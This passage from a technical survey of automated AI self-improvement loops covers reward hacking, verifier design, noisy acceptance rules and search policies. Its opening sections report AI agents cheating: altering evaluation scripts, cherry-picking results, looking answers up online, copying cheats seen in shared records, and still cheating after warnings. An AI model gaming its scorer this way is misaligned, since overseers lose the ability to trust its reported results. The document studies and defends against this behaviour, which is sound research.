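Even the lowest rate matters in a long loop. If an agent cheats in 0.8% of runs and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one cheat in 100 rounds is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. A particular loop may offer more or fewer opportunities to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios. But a cheat does more damage in a loop, because if it raises the score, it becomes the incumbent and later rounds build on it.

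Rejecting the cheat may not be enough either if later agents can see it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that shared a record of their team's submissions. When the record showed a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. Most agents that saw a cheat marked as rejected also copied it. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat. A loop that shows its history to the agent could spread cheats in a similar way, so deleting them from the history seems safer than labeling them as failures.

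### Protecting the score

The simplest defense is to keep the scoring code out of the agent's reach. AIRA2 keeps it in a separate container. Alonso and colleagues made their evaluation script read-only and recorded its checksum, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. In early trials of the 3-SAT project, agents with fewer restrictions changed the evaluation scripts and picked out favorable results, so the researchers limited what each agent could access.

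Separating the scorer from the agent protects the scorer from tampering but doesn't make it correct. Separation also doesn't stop an agent from finding the answers elsewhere. The agent that looked up the answers to the financial questions found them on the internet, without touching the scorer. Such tasks require cutting off internet access or using unpublished data. Neither step helps if the model memorized the answers in training.

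A user can test the verifier before the loop starts. For several benchmarks, Zhang, Bai and colleagues confirmed that the official verifier accepted a reference solution, rejected at least some incorrect or incomplete attempts, and gave the same verdicts in three repeated runs. They also deleted individual checks to see whether any attempt's verdict changed. If none did, their attempts weren't testing that check. These tests catch crude errors with little effort, but they can't cover everything an agent might try.

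Telling the agent not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't reliably prevent it. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a strict warning cut the cheating rate on security tasks from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight of 22 models still passed tasks by cheating.

Detecting cheating usually depends on a person or another model reading the transcripts, and both miss some cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in command-line tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. In an improvement loop, taking a planted shortcut would show that the agent is willing to cheat, but an agent that avoided it might still use a flaw that nobody had planted.

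### Ranking by several objectives

Another defense is to make the agent satisfy many scores at once. In the 3-SAT project, a language model wrote new scoring functions as the search went on, 42 in all. Each one ranked every solver, and a weighted vote combined the rankings:

$$C_j = \sum_i w_i \, \frac{R_{ij}}{n-1}$$

Here R_ij is the rank that scoring function i gives to solver j, counting from 0 for the best, and n is the number of solvers. A lower C_j is better. The weight w_i is larger for functions whose rankings agree with most of the others and smaller for older functions. A function whose rankings tend to disagree with the rest gets no weight.

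One score had ranked a solver second because of its results on small puzzles alone, but the vote ranked it 172nd. The top solver under the vote needed a median of 655,000 steps on puzzles with 2,560 variables. A tuned version of the starting solver had not reached its median on those puzzles after 25 million steps.

It is less clear that the vote improved the search. Zhang and colleagues also ran the search twice with only the expert's original score, the one that had overrated the untested solver. One run produced the fastest solver of the project, at 497,000 steps, but the other never got beyond puzzles of 640 variables. The two runs with the full vote reached 1,280 and 1,810 variables. These results fit their view that the vote is steadier, but two runs of each kind are too few to establish it.

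Voting gives the wrong result when most of the functions share a mistake, and adding more votes doesn't fix this. All 42 functions came from the same language model, which makes shared mistakes more likely. They also use the same experimental results, so a falsified measurement would skew every vote.

### Verifiers that an agent writes

Most real tasks come without a verifier, and writing one by hand takes expert time. Zhang, Bai and colleagues built Veritas, a system in which a coding agent writes the verifier. The agent sees the task and the starting files, but no solution or attempts. It also gets a list of the evidence the verifier will have, a library of about 19,600 rules that experts in fields such as law and finance take for granted, and nine principles for writing checks.

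An agent can claim to have done something it hasn't, such as canceling a booking. The verifier therefore compares the database before and after the attempt, and uses the transcript only when that comparison can't show whether the agent succeeded.

To measure quality, the researchers compared the new verifiers' verdicts with those of the official ones, using Cohen's kappa. This statistic corrects the observed agreement p_o for the agreement p_e that chance alone would produce:

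$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa measures how well a verifier's verdicts agree with the correct ones, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. A missing verdict counted as wrong. With the same language model throughout, Veritas scored 0.79 on customer-service tasks, 0.72 on software bugs, 0.55 on scientific tasks and 0.47 on general command-line tasks. The best of seven ordinary coding agents scored 0.73, 0.69, 0.47 and 0.39, in the same order. If half of all attempts were correct and the verifier passed half, a kappa of 0.79 would mean it gave the right verdict about 89% of the time, and a kappa of 0.47 about 73%.

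The verifiers from Veritas mostly erred by rejecting correct work. On the command-line tasks, they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, which are correct by construction. Official verifiers more often make the opposite mistake and accept wrong work.

In a loop, a verifier that rejects 55% of real improvements cuts the chance of progress per round to 45% of what it would otherwise be, so the average wait for an improvement more than doubles. A verifier that accepts wrong work replaces the incumbent with a bad version, and each extra round gives the agent another chance to produce an error the verifier misses. When experiments take little time and compute, an overly strict verifier may therefore be better than an overly lenient one. Zhang and colleagues have not yet run Veritas's verifiers inside an improvement loop, where an agent would be trying to produce candidates that pass them.

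## Deciding whether to keep a change when scores are noisy

Autoresearch keeps a change if it improves the score at all, a rule researchers call *greedy acceptance*. This would be the right rule if scores were exact, but when scores are noisy, it also keeps candidates that scored well by luck. A loop that tries several candidates per round tends to pick a lucky one.

### The winner's curse in one round

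Hu and Tang model a single round in which N candidates and the incumbent answer the same n questions. Let Δ_k be the true effect of candidate k, meaning how much better it is than the incumbent. Its measured gain is

$$\hat\Delta_k = \Delta_k + c + \eta_k$$

- The true effects Δ_k have mean μ and spread (standard deviation) σ. After the first round μ is usually negative, because most rewrites do harm.
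- The shared error c comes from the incumbent. If the incumbent happens to do badly on these questions, every candidate looks better by the same amount.
- The individual error η_k is candidate k's own luck. Its standard deviation e shrinks with the square root of n.

The shared error moves all the candidates together, so it has no effect on which one scores highest. That depends on Δ_k + η_k, which has a standard deviation of √(σ² + e²). The highest of N draws from a normal distribution lies κ_N standard deviations above the mean on average, where κ is 1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for sixteen. On fresh questions the shared error averages zero, so the winner's apparent gain is on average

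$$\mu + \kappa_N\sqrt{\sigma^2+e^2}$$

Only part of the winner's lead over the average candidate is real. For normal distributions, the real part is the share of the variance that comes from true differences, h = σ²/(σ² + e²). Animal breeders use the same formula to predict how much of a selected parent's advantage its offspring will inherit. The winner's true gain is therefore

$$\mu + h\,\kappa_N\sqrt{\sigma^2+e^2}$$

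The difference between the two formulas is the winner's curse. For example, a loop might test four candidates per round, with an average effect of −3 points, a spread of 3 points and an individual error variance of 0.05 per question.

| | 16 questions | 256 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Individual error e | 5.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Winner's lead over the average candidate | 6.5 points | 3.4 points |
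| Share of that lead that is real | 22% | 82% |
| Apparent gain over the incumbent | +3.5 points | +0.4 points |
| True gain over the incumbent | −1.5 points | −0.2 points |

With 16 questions, the chosen candidate appears about 3.5 points better than the incumbent but is actually about 1.5 points worse. With 256 questions, it appears 0.4 points better but is actually 0.2 points worse.

To check the formula, Hu and Tang picked each round's winner using a sample of their 600 held-out questions, then measured its lead again on the rest. Across nine settings and sample sizes from 8 to 256, the formula predicted the real share of the lead with an average error of 0.06. With 16 questions, only 1% to 51% of the winner's lead was real.

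A loop that tries one candidate per round has the same problem, because it keeps only the changes that look good. Suppose a change makes the artifact 5 points worse, and the measured difference has a standard error of 5 points. The loop will keep the change 16% of the time, and in those cases the change will appear to be 2.6 points better on average.

### Setting a higher threshold

Hu and Tang also derive the threshold that gives the largest expected improvement in a single round. If the candidates' errors are independent, the loop should accept the winner only if its measured gain is above

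$$\tau^* = -\mu\,\frac{e^2}{\sigma^2}$$

This rule is a Bayes rule because it combines the measurement with prior knowledge of such changes. The threshold is high when most changes do harm, when scores are noisy, or when the candidates barely differ. Greedy acceptance, which uses a threshold of zero, is optimal only if the average effect of a change is zero.

The example shows how much the threshold is worth, leaving out the shared error:

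| | 16 questions | 256 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Best threshold | 10.4 points | 0.65 points |
| Greedy: rounds that accept a change | 78% | 55% |
| Greedy: average true gain per round | −0.93 points | +0.63 points |
| Threshold: rounds that accept a change | 7% | 44% |
| Threshold: average true gain per round | +0.03 points | +0.66 points |

Scores on 16 questions move in steps of 6.25 points, so the left column is approximate. With 16 questions, the threshold prevents the losses but gains almost nothing, because so few candidates pass it. With 256, greedy acceptance does nearly as well as the threshold. Most of the benefit comes from using more questions, which requires sixteen times as much evaluation.

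Using the threshold also requires knowing μ and σ. Hu and Tang estimated them from pilot runs with a large evaluation set, which most users of these loops don't have.

If all candidates are equally harmful, a threshold can help only by rejecting them all. In that case, greedy acceptance on fresh questions lowers true quality with every change it accepts, even though each one looked like a gain. Trying more candidates per round makes this worse because it raises the chance that one of them looks good.

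### Tests that a candidate must pass

Another approach is to accept a change only if the evidence for it passes a statistical test. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a betting game as the test. It runs the candidate and the incumbent on the same questions and skips those that both get right or both get wrong. The game starts with a wealth of 1 and bets half the current wealth on the candidate at each remaining question. The wealth grows by half if the candidate got the question right and halves if the incumbent did.

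The loop accepts the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20. Eight wins in a row are enough (1.5⁸ = 25.6). If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are fair at best, so the expected wealth never rises above 1 and the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. This bound holds no matter when the test stops, so the loop can save evaluations by stopping once the result is clear.

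ZayxShawn tested the rule on small Qwen2.5 models that solved school mathematics problems, reusing the same 40 questions to select changes. In the first experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so there was one large improvement to find. PACE accepted only the removal of that instruction. Greedy acceptance kept about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them brought no gain on 120 separate questions. In the second experiment, there was no large improvement to find, and the models' answers were partly random. Greedy acceptance kept 13 to 21 changes per run, 72% to 100% of them brought no gain, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points. PACE accepted fewer than one change per run.

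The first experiment was an easy case, because removing the harmful instruction raised accuracy by 57 points or more. With a milder instruction, whose removal could raise accuracy by about 18 points, PACE gained 14 points and greedy acceptance gained 18. A test that rarely accepts bad changes will also reject some good ones, especially those that bring small gains.

PACE's guarantee also applies to each candidate separately, so a run that tests 100 useless candidates may accept up to five of them on average. *SGM* (Statistical Gödel Machine, 2025) instead divides a fixed error budget across the whole run and requires fresh evidence for each change. Dividing 5% evenly among 100 candidates would raise PACE's target from 20 to 2,000, which takes 19 wins in a row to reach instead of eight.

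### Acceptance rules over whole runs

Hu and Tang compared several rules on single decisions, using fresh questions each time. The table gives the average change in held-out accuracy per decision.

| Rule | 16 questions | 128 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | −0.47 points | +0.50 points |
| PACE | +0.02 points | +0.43 points |
| Standard paired test at the 5% level | +0.06 points | +0.49 points |
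| Bayes rule with pilot data | +0.28 points | +0.66 points |
| Perfect knowledge of the candidates | +1.40 points | +1.61 points |

With 16 questions, every alternative beats greedy acceptance, mostly by accepting changes less often. PACE accepts almost no changes, because a 16-question set rarely contains the eight extra wins it requires.

Real loops make many decisions in a row and reuse the same questions. To test whether the advantage survives, Hu and Tang ran a pre-registered study, for which they wrote down the design and hypotheses before the first run. They tried each rule in eight runs of 20 rounds on each of four combinations of model and task. One of the rules was select-then-confirm, which picks the winner on half of the questions and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half. These are the average gains in held-out accuracy over the starting instruction,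 in points:

| Model and task | Greedy, 16 questions | Paired test, 16 | Select-then-confirm, 16 | Bayes rule, 16 | Greedy, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, question types (TREC) | 13.7 | 6.3 | 15.8 | 12.4 | 24.2 |
| 7B, question types (TREC) | 14.0 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 11.5 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, bank messages (Banking77) | −0.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | −4.3 | 3.1 |

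None of the tested rules reliably beat greedy acceptance. Averaged over the four combinations, the Bayes rule ended 2.1 points below it and select-then-confirm 1.6 below, with standard errors of just over a point. The paired test was too strict for so few questions and accepted only three changes in 16 runs on TREC. With 64 questions, no rule was consistently ahead either.

The study was likely to detect an advantage for the Bayes rule only if it was at least 3.2 points, so it could have missed a smaller one. It also didn't include PACE. In earlier exploratory runs on TREC with 16 questions, a similar betting test accepted no changes, while greedy acceptance gained 15.8 points.

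Greedy loops also ended with inflated scores. When they selected on 16 questions, the last score was 13 to 20 points too high, judged by the held-out questions, and when they selected on 256, it was 1 to 5 points too high. On Banking77, the average score on 16 questions rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

### Lock-in

Reusing the same questions lets an incumbent keep a lucky score. Suppose a candidate's true accuracy is 60%, but it scores 75% on the selection set and becomes the incumbent. On fresh questions, it would probably score about 60%. On the same questions, it scores 75% again, so a later candidate with a true accuracy of 65% will probably lose to it. Hu and Tang call this *lock-in*.

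Lock-in works like the raised threshold that the Bayes rule recommends, but no one sets how high it is. Greedy acceptance on reused questions is therefore already stricter than it looks, which may be why the stricter rules brought no benefit over whole runs.

Several measurements fit this explanation. By the second half of the runs, the incumbent's score was inflated by 13.6 points on 16 questions, compared with 1.7 points on 256. With 16 questions, changes accepted in the first round, when no earlier decision had used the questions, overstated their gains by 9.1 points on average, and the model for fresh questions predicts 9.0. Changes accepted later overstated their gains by only 5.2 points, where the same model predicts 9.7, because the incumbent had itself won on those questions and its inflated score made it harder for a merely lucky candidate to win.

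Hu and Tang also tried drawing new questions every round, in one setting with three runs. The loops accepted twice as many changes as they did with reused questions, but 39% of the accepted changes were harmful, up from 25%, and the loops gained 14.4 points instead of 21.3. So lock-in may have done more good than harm in that setting, but three runs are too few to establish this, and the runs with new questions also had fewer valid candidates per round.

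It is equally uncertain how much lock-in hurts results. In the second half of the runs, 16% of candidates did better than the incumbent on the held-out questions, but only 1.7% did so on the selection set. Most of the apparent missed improvements were smaller than the measurement error of 1.8 points, so they may not have been improvements.

### Averages that hide losses

*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favorable result for strict rules. Its loop edits a skill document, which is a file of instructions for an agent, and compares the old and new versions question by question. To pass, an edit must win on more questions than it loses, by a larger margin than chance would produce. The rule can also weight losses more heavily than wins, and it limits the share of solved questions that an edit may break. For example, an edit with eight wins and no losses passes, but one with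 five wins and three losses doesn't.

SAGE had a higher final score than greedy acceptance in all 20 combinations of five benchmarks and four models, with the same proposer and budget. On a mathematics benchmark with DeepSeek-V4, greedy acceptance kept edits that broke 36.5% of the questions the agent could already solve, and SAGE cut this to zero. That reduction is partly because SAGE's rule rejects such edits by design, so the final scores are the stronger evidence.

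This doesn't directly contradict Hu and Tang, because the setups differ. SAGE's users tune its three settings on extra held-out data, and its models are far larger than those in Hu and Tang's study, which rewrote their own short instructions. A strict rule may help when greedy acceptance keeps very destructive edits and there are enough questions to detect those edits. No one has yet tested both the strict and greedy rules in both kinds of loop.

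Questions that an edit breaks matter more when people use every accepted version, as with an agent that updates itself while in service. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) shows that checking each category of task against the last accepted version isn't enough. If each edit may lower a category's score by up to 2 points, ten accepted edits can lower it by 20. Comparing with the starting version instead limits the total drop to 2 points, apart from measurement error. In 13 of 30 prompt-editing runs that checked only the average, a category dropped badly at some point while the average rose. This happened in none of 30 runs with checks against the starting version or against each category's best score so far.

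### Inflated scores in prompt optimizers

Hu and Tang found the same inflation in two widely used prompt optimizers. GEPA keeps a growing pool of prompts and returns the one that scores best on a validation set, which is the selection set here. MIPROv2 writes a fixed set of instructions, then searches among them. In both cases, a small Qwen model did the tasks and a larger one wrote the prompts.

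| Optimizer and task | Validation questions | Gain in validation score | Gain in held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| GEPA, TREC | 256 | 15.9 points | 18.9 points |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 18.8 points | 1.2 points |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 256 | 2.9 points | 1.2 points |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 16 | 11.2 points | 5.8 points |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 256 | 12.1 points | 11.4 points |
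| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 16 | 5.0 points | −1.6 points |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 256 | 2.5 points | 0.1 points |

A larger validation set made GEPA's scores more accurate but did not improve its prompts. The total number of evaluations was the same for both set sizes, so GEPA could try many more prompts with the small set of 16 questions. In longer runs, it collected 91 prompts with the small set and nine with the large one. MIPROv2 chose from the same instructions regardless of the set's size, and on TREC the larger set doubled its actual gain.

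The formulas for the winner's curse show how testing more candidates can make up for noisier scores. In the earlier example, 256 evaluations can cover four candidates on 64 questions each or sixteen candidates on 16 questions each. The winner's true gain is slightly better with sixteen candidates (−0.5 points, compared with −0.7 for four), but its apparent gain is much more inflated (+8.2 points, compared with +1.2). A small selection set can therefore be reasonable for search even when its scores are a very poor measure of progress.

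The remedy that needs the fewest extra evaluations is to measure progress on questions not used for selection. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest instructions on 64 such questions. For a loop with 16 selection questions, this increased the number of evaluations by a tenth. It removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still about as large as many real gains.

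*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers a more elaborate method for comparing systems after tuning. The method freezes a shortlist of candidates, repeatedly splits a new set of questions in two, weights the candidates by their scores on one part and measures them on the other. This gives valid confidence intervals for a weighted mix of the shortlist, but that mix may differ from the single version a user would deploy. With the weights in the paper's main experiments, a candidate that scores 80% counts only 1.22 times as much as one that scores 60%.

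### Re-scoring both versions

Li studies a loop without lock-in, which scores both the incumbent and the candidate on a fresh minibatch (a small random sample of tasks) at every comparison. GEPA does the same when it first checks a new prompt. An incumbent that won by luck loses that advantage at the next comparison, but a good incumbent can also lose to a worse candidate, so true quality can fall as well as rise.

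Li calculates where these effects balance in the long run. Let π₀(x) be the share of time that the model would spend at version x if the loop accepted every edit. The calculation has four steps:

1. Assume that K depends only on the current version and is reversible, so that without selection the moves between x and y balance.
2. Assume that the chance of accepting y over x is 1/(1 + e^(−β(f(y)−f(x)))). The number β measures how reliably the comparison picks the better version. At β = 0 it is a coin flip.
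3. Divide this chance by the chance of accepting x over y. The result is e^(β(f(y)−f(x))), so selection favors moves toward the better version by exactly this factor.
4. For the moves in both directions to balance again, the time spent at y must grow by the same factor relative to the time spent at x.

The long-run distribution is therefore the proposer's own, weighted by the exponential of quality:

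$$\pi_\beta(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\,e^{\beta f(x)}$$

In physics, the same formula describes how often a warm object is in each of its possible states, with energy in place of quality and 1/β as the temperature. At a high temperature (a small β), the loop wanders almost as if there were no selection. At a low temperature, it spends most of its time at the best versions. For a minibatch of m tasks,

$$\beta \approx 1.6\,\frac{\sqrt{m}}{\tau}$$

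where τ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two versions' scores on a single task.

Suppose there are only two programs, one 5 points better than the other, and the model alone would spend 10% of its time at the better one. With τ = 0.32 and 16 tasks per minibatch, β is 20 and the weight of the better program grows by a factor of e¹, so the loop spends 23% of its time there. With 256 tasks, β is 80 and the weight grows by a factor of e⁴, so the loop spends 86% of its time there. Using 16 times as many tasks lowers the temperature by a factor of only four, but this can have a large effect because the weight depends exponentially on the inverse temperature β.

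The formula is exact only if the noise follows a logistic distribution. For other symmetric noise, Li proves it only in the limit of very small edits. The expression for β is a further approximation, because τ differs between pairs of versions. The formula also applies only once the loop has run long enough for its starting point to stop mattering. Language models probably violate reversibility, and many of their edits are large, so only experiments can show whether the formula is useful.

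### Storing the incumbent's score

Many program-search systems score each new candidate once and compare that score with the stored score of the current best candidate. The stored score can only go up, so the temperature formula doesn't apply. If the noise is unbounded, the stored score keeps rising even after true quality has stopped improving.

In Li's simulations, storing scores still worked better than re-scoring. After 32,768 evaluations with very noisy scores, the loop that stored scores had reached a true quality of 4.3, measured in standard deviations of fresh samples, while the re-scoring loop had stayed near 1.1. Re-scoring also uses two evaluations per comparison instead of one.

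An exploratory run with a language model showed no such advantage within 400 evaluations. The artifacts were again bin-packing programs, scored on random samples of packing problems. With one problem per comparison, the final program's stored score was too high by 0.015, three times the gain in true quality from using 64 problems instead of one. The loop that relied on stored scores accepted no proposals in the second half of the run, while the re-scoring loop accepted about eight.

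One likely reason for the difference is that the re-scoring loop gives both programs the same problems, so the problems' difficulty cancels out. A stored score comes from different problems, which nearly doubled the noise in each comparison. Hu and Tang's loops lie between these two designs. They give both versions the same questions, which cancels out difficulty, but they reuse those questions for the whole run, so luck doesn't cancel out.

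### Tests of the temperature prediction

Li used this formula to make the bin-packing predictions mentioned earlier. Li let the model edit freely and weighted the resulting programs by e^(βf). The tests covered seven combinations of task, model and instruction, six on bin packing and one on planning short tours through a set of cities.

The predicted direction was right in six of the seven cases. Larger minibatches led to better programs, as any theory of noisy selection would predict. Predicting the exact level was a harder test, and the bin-packing predictions failed it. They were too high for loops that edit the current program and mostly too low for loops that write new ones. The tour-planning results varied too much to support a conclusion.

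The loops might not have settled by step 150, so Li extended some runs to 300 steps. Loops that started from a very good program should have fallen to the predicted level and stayed there, but those instructed to make small edits ended up below it.

Li then started runs from twelve programs of equal quality, six produced by free editing and six selected by earlier searches. After 300 steps, runs from the first group were at the predicted level of 0.9535, and runs from the second were at 0.9525. The gap only narrowly met the criterion Li had set in advance, and leaving out a single program usually makes it miss that criterion. But if the starting point still mattered after 300 steps, the loops had not reached their long-run distribution, and the formula's central claim remains untested.

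Li had also noticed that, on bin packing, the loop fell further short of the prediction when a program's quality more closely resembled that of the program it came from. Two new bin-packing settings confirmed the direction of this pattern.

The formula's predictions did not hold for prompts. In the prompt test, a model improved instructions for counting letters in lists of words. With four tasks per minibatch, the formula predicted accuracies of 47% and 67% for two kinds of edit, but the loops reached 76% and 78%. The error was larger for the kind of edit that kept new prompts more similar to their parents, and it was in the opposite direction from the error in bin packing.

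Li's explanation is that the free edits used for the prediction had damaged the prompts, but no experiment has tested this. The prompts' average accuracy fell from 61% to 41% within 40 steps, and the prediction was based on later prompts, none of which exceeded 73%. Weighting a sample can't produce a prediction above the sample's highest value, so the prediction couldn't exceed 73% either.

### Guarantees for a reused test set

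Researchers studied the statistics of reused test sets before language-model agents existed. In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues helped found the field of adaptive data analysis, which studies how far test results remain valid when an analyst chooses each new test after seeing the earlier results. That year, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a leaderboard for machine-learning competitions that shows a new score only when it beats the previous best by a clear margin. Both approaches limit how much people can learn about the test set from the results they see.

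Hamm and Zhang apply this idea to improvement loops. Their rule accepts a change only if the measured gain exceeds the largest likely error, so true quality rises with every accepted change. Their formula assumes worst-case noise and requires about 3,000 fresh questions to be 95% sure that one measured gain is within 5 points of the true gain. Extending that guarantee to 100 rounds requires about 6,600 fresh questions per round, or 660,000 in all.

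A loop can reuse one set of questions if the proposer learns only whether each change passed and never sees the scores or the questions. A run of T rounds with at most k acceptances then has at most (T + 1)^k possible histories, and a large enough set can be reliable for all of them at once. For 100 rounds and at most ten acceptances, the set needs about 44,000 questions, which is far fewer than 660,000 but far more than the 16 to 256 that Hu and Tang's loops used.

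Most loops reveal more than this to the agent. Autoresearch's agent sees every score, and even AIRA2, which hides its labels, returns a number for each script. Theory gives the size of the winner's curse and the best threshold for a single decision on fresh questions. It doesn't yet predict whether a stricter rule will produce a better artifact than greedy acceptance over a long run on a small, visible and reused set, and experimental results conflict.

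## Choosing which earlier version to build on

Autoresearch keeps only the current best version, so it always edits that one. Other agents store dozens of versions and use methods from game-playing programs and evolutionary computing to choose which one to edit next.

### The policies as algorithms

Greedy search, or hill climbing, always builds on the best version so far. Best-first tree search keeps every version but also builds on the highest-scoring one, so in practice it differs from greedy search mainly in its extra rules, such as AIDE's rules for writing several drafts and repairing crashed scripts. AI Scientist v2 divides its run into four stages: a basic implementation (10% of the steps), tuning (20%), more creative changes (50%) and refinement (20%). It also adds a journal of earlier successes and failures to the prompt.

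Monte Carlo tree search repeats four steps:

1. Follow the selection formula given earlier down from the root of the tree, weighing average scores against visit counts at each fork.
2. Ask the model for one or more new versions of the script at the end of that path.
3. Run them and read their scores.
4. Update the average and the visit count of every version on the path back to the root.

The averages in step 4 suit games better than program search. In a game, the bad outcomes that could follow a move matter because the opponent may force them, but a loop can discard its bad edits. Suppose one branch contains scripts that score 0.80, 0.50 and 0.20, and another contains three that score 0.60. The first averages 0.50 and the second 0.60, so if both have been visited equally often, the search picks the second, although the best script is in the first.

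Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *MARS*, adapt this search to runs with a time limit. Their agent rescales each script's score to a number G between 0 and 1 and adjusts it for the script's running time t, relative to the limit L:

$$R = G\left(\frac{t}{L}\right)^{-0.07}$$

If two scripts are equally accurate but one takes an hour and the other takes four, the faster one gets a 10% higher reward (4^0.07 ≈ 1.10). The agent edits each working script at most twice and returns to the root for a new draft when the best score stops improving.

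Evolutionary systems choose parents from a population of earlier versions. OpenEvolve, an open-source system modeled on AlphaEvolve, sorts programs into a grid of 25 cells by length and by how much they differ from other programs. Each cell keeps only its best program, so an unusual program competes only with similar ones. OpenEvolve also runs several populations, called islands, which evolve separately and occasionally exchange their best programs.

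AIRA2 has a simpler evolutionary rule. It ranks the N versions in its population by score and chooses the version with rank r with probability

$$p(r) = \frac{(N-r+1)^{1/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} j^{1/T}}$$

The temperature T sets how strongly the rule favors the best versions. AIRA2 uses T = 0.2, which raises each term to the fifth power. With ten versions, the best has a weight of 10⁵ = 100,000 and the second-best has 9⁵ = 59,049, out of a total of 220,825.

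| Rank | Chance of being the parent |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45.3% |
| 2 | 26.7% |
| 3 | 14.8% |
| 4 | 7.6% |
| 5 | 3.5% |
| 6 to 10 together | 2.0% |

Hambardzumyan and colleagues use ranks because the sizes of scores aren't comparable across tasks. The rule becomes less greedy as the population grows. With 100 versions, it picks the best one as the parent 6% of the time and one of the top ten 47% of the time.

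### Six agents under the same conditions

*FML-bench*, from May 2026, is the most controlled comparison of these policies, because its six agents share one model and one code editor and differ mainly in how they choose what to try. Each agent tried to improve published code on 18 tasks, with three runs of 100 experiments per task. Each experiment could take up to 40 minutes on one GPU. The agents saw only validation scores, and the benchmark then tested the version with the best validation score on a separate test set.

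For most tasks, the benchmark divides the improvement by the difference between the worst and best possible scores. Raising accuracy from 45% to 65% therefore counts as an improvement of 0.20. An agent's win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons it won across all tasks. The table includes AdaptiveSearch, which the researchers built afterwards.

| Agent | Search policy | Average improvement | Win rate |
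|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveSearch | Greedy, then several branches | 0.208 | 58.6% |
| AI Scientist v2 | Best-first tree in four stages | 0.193 | 56.2% |
| Autoresearch | Greedy | 0.192 | 56.2% |
| AIDE | Several drafts, then improves the best | 0.178 | 49.4% |
| OpenEvolve | Evolution on islands | 0.151 | 52.8% |
| AI Scientist v1 | Separate ideas, each developed alone | 0.132 | 40.4% |
| AIRA | Monte Carlo tree search | 0.132 | 28.4% |

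Autoresearch, the simplest of the six original agents, did as well as the most complex, AI Scientist v2. This may be partly because both build on the best version so far, though AI Scientist v2 does so within each stage. Of the two agents with the lowest averages, one never uses the results of one idea to choose another, and the other judges each branch by its average.

Small differences in this table mean little. On one task, learning new classes of images without forgetting old ones, AI Scientist v2 scored 0.727 in one run and averaged about 0.16 in the other two. Without that one run, its overall average would fall from 0.193 to 0.182. Two tasks, this one and another on protecting the privacy of training data, also account for about four fifths of the gap between autoresearch and each of the two lowest agents. AIRA's low win rate is better evidence against its policy, because a win rate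 doesn't depend on the size of any one difference.

The benchmark also removed parts of the original agents, such as their own editors and literature searches, so an agent designed around them may do better in its full form.

Monte Carlo tree search did better when time was limited. On 22 easier Kaggle competitions with a 24-hour limit, Chen and colleagues' time-aware version beat both greedy search and the ordinary version of tree search. About 19.5% of its scripts improved on the best so far, compared with 16.1% for the ordinary version, though the standard errors are 1.5 and 1.3 points. FML-bench counts experiments rather than time, so an agent gains nothing there by preferring fast scripts.

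### Dense and sparse improvements

*FML-bench* attributes the tie at the top to differences in task density, because greedy search suits dense tasks and broader search suits sparse ones. To test this, the researchers split the tasks in half by a measure of density. Autoresearch had the highest average improvement on the nine dense tasks, 0.349. On the nine sparse tasks its average was 0.035, which placed it sixth of seven, behind agents including AI Scientist v2 (0.067) and OpenEvolve (0.062).

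The sparse result comes almost entirely from two tasks. On recognizing digits whose colors are misleading, AI Scientist v2 scored 0.245 and autoresearch 0.067. On learning image features without labels, they scored 0.113 and 0.003. On the other seven sparse tasks, the two agents' averages were almost identical, and autoresearch had the best result of the original six agents on two of those seven.

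The density measure is also a poor match for the explanation, which is about p, the chance that an edit helps. The measure mostly reflects how large the improvements are. It adds up the improvements of every version that beat the starting program and divides by the sum of their distances from that program. It ignores versions that didn't beat the starting program, so a task where one edit in a hundred works, but works very well, would count as dense.

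AdaptiveSearch applies the explanation. It begins as a greedy search and switches permanently to up to three branches if the best score has risen by 0.025 or less over the last 50 experiments. The branches start from the best versions so far, and each has to begin with a different kind of method. The check can't happen before experiment 51, and autoresearch's average gain on sparse tasks was only 0.035 over a whole run, so AdaptiveSearch probably switches near the halfway point on many of them.

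Its lead over AI Scientist v2 is 0.015, not much more than one exceptional run can contribute. Besides the switch, it also differs from autoresearch in its prompts. After switching, it prompts the model to make deeper changes if the search has stayed close to the starting program, or to narrow its focus if the search has scattered. To decide what counts as close, it uses the largest distance that any agent covered on the same task in the main experiment, which wouldn't be known for a new task.

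### Which measures of exploration went with success

The benchmark also recorded how each agent explored. A separate model, GraphCodeBERT, converted every version of the code into a list of numbers, so that programs with a similar structure lie close together. *Reach* is the largest distance from the starting program. The *effective dimension* estimates how many directions the search spread into. If λ_i is the variance of the versions along direction i, it is

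$$D = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Two directions with equal variance give D = 2. Variances of 9 and 1 give D = 1.2, because nearly all the movement is along one line.

Across the 324 runs of the original six agents, four of the twelve measures had a statistically significant correlation with the final improvement. The table lists these four and three of the other eight.

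| Measure | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
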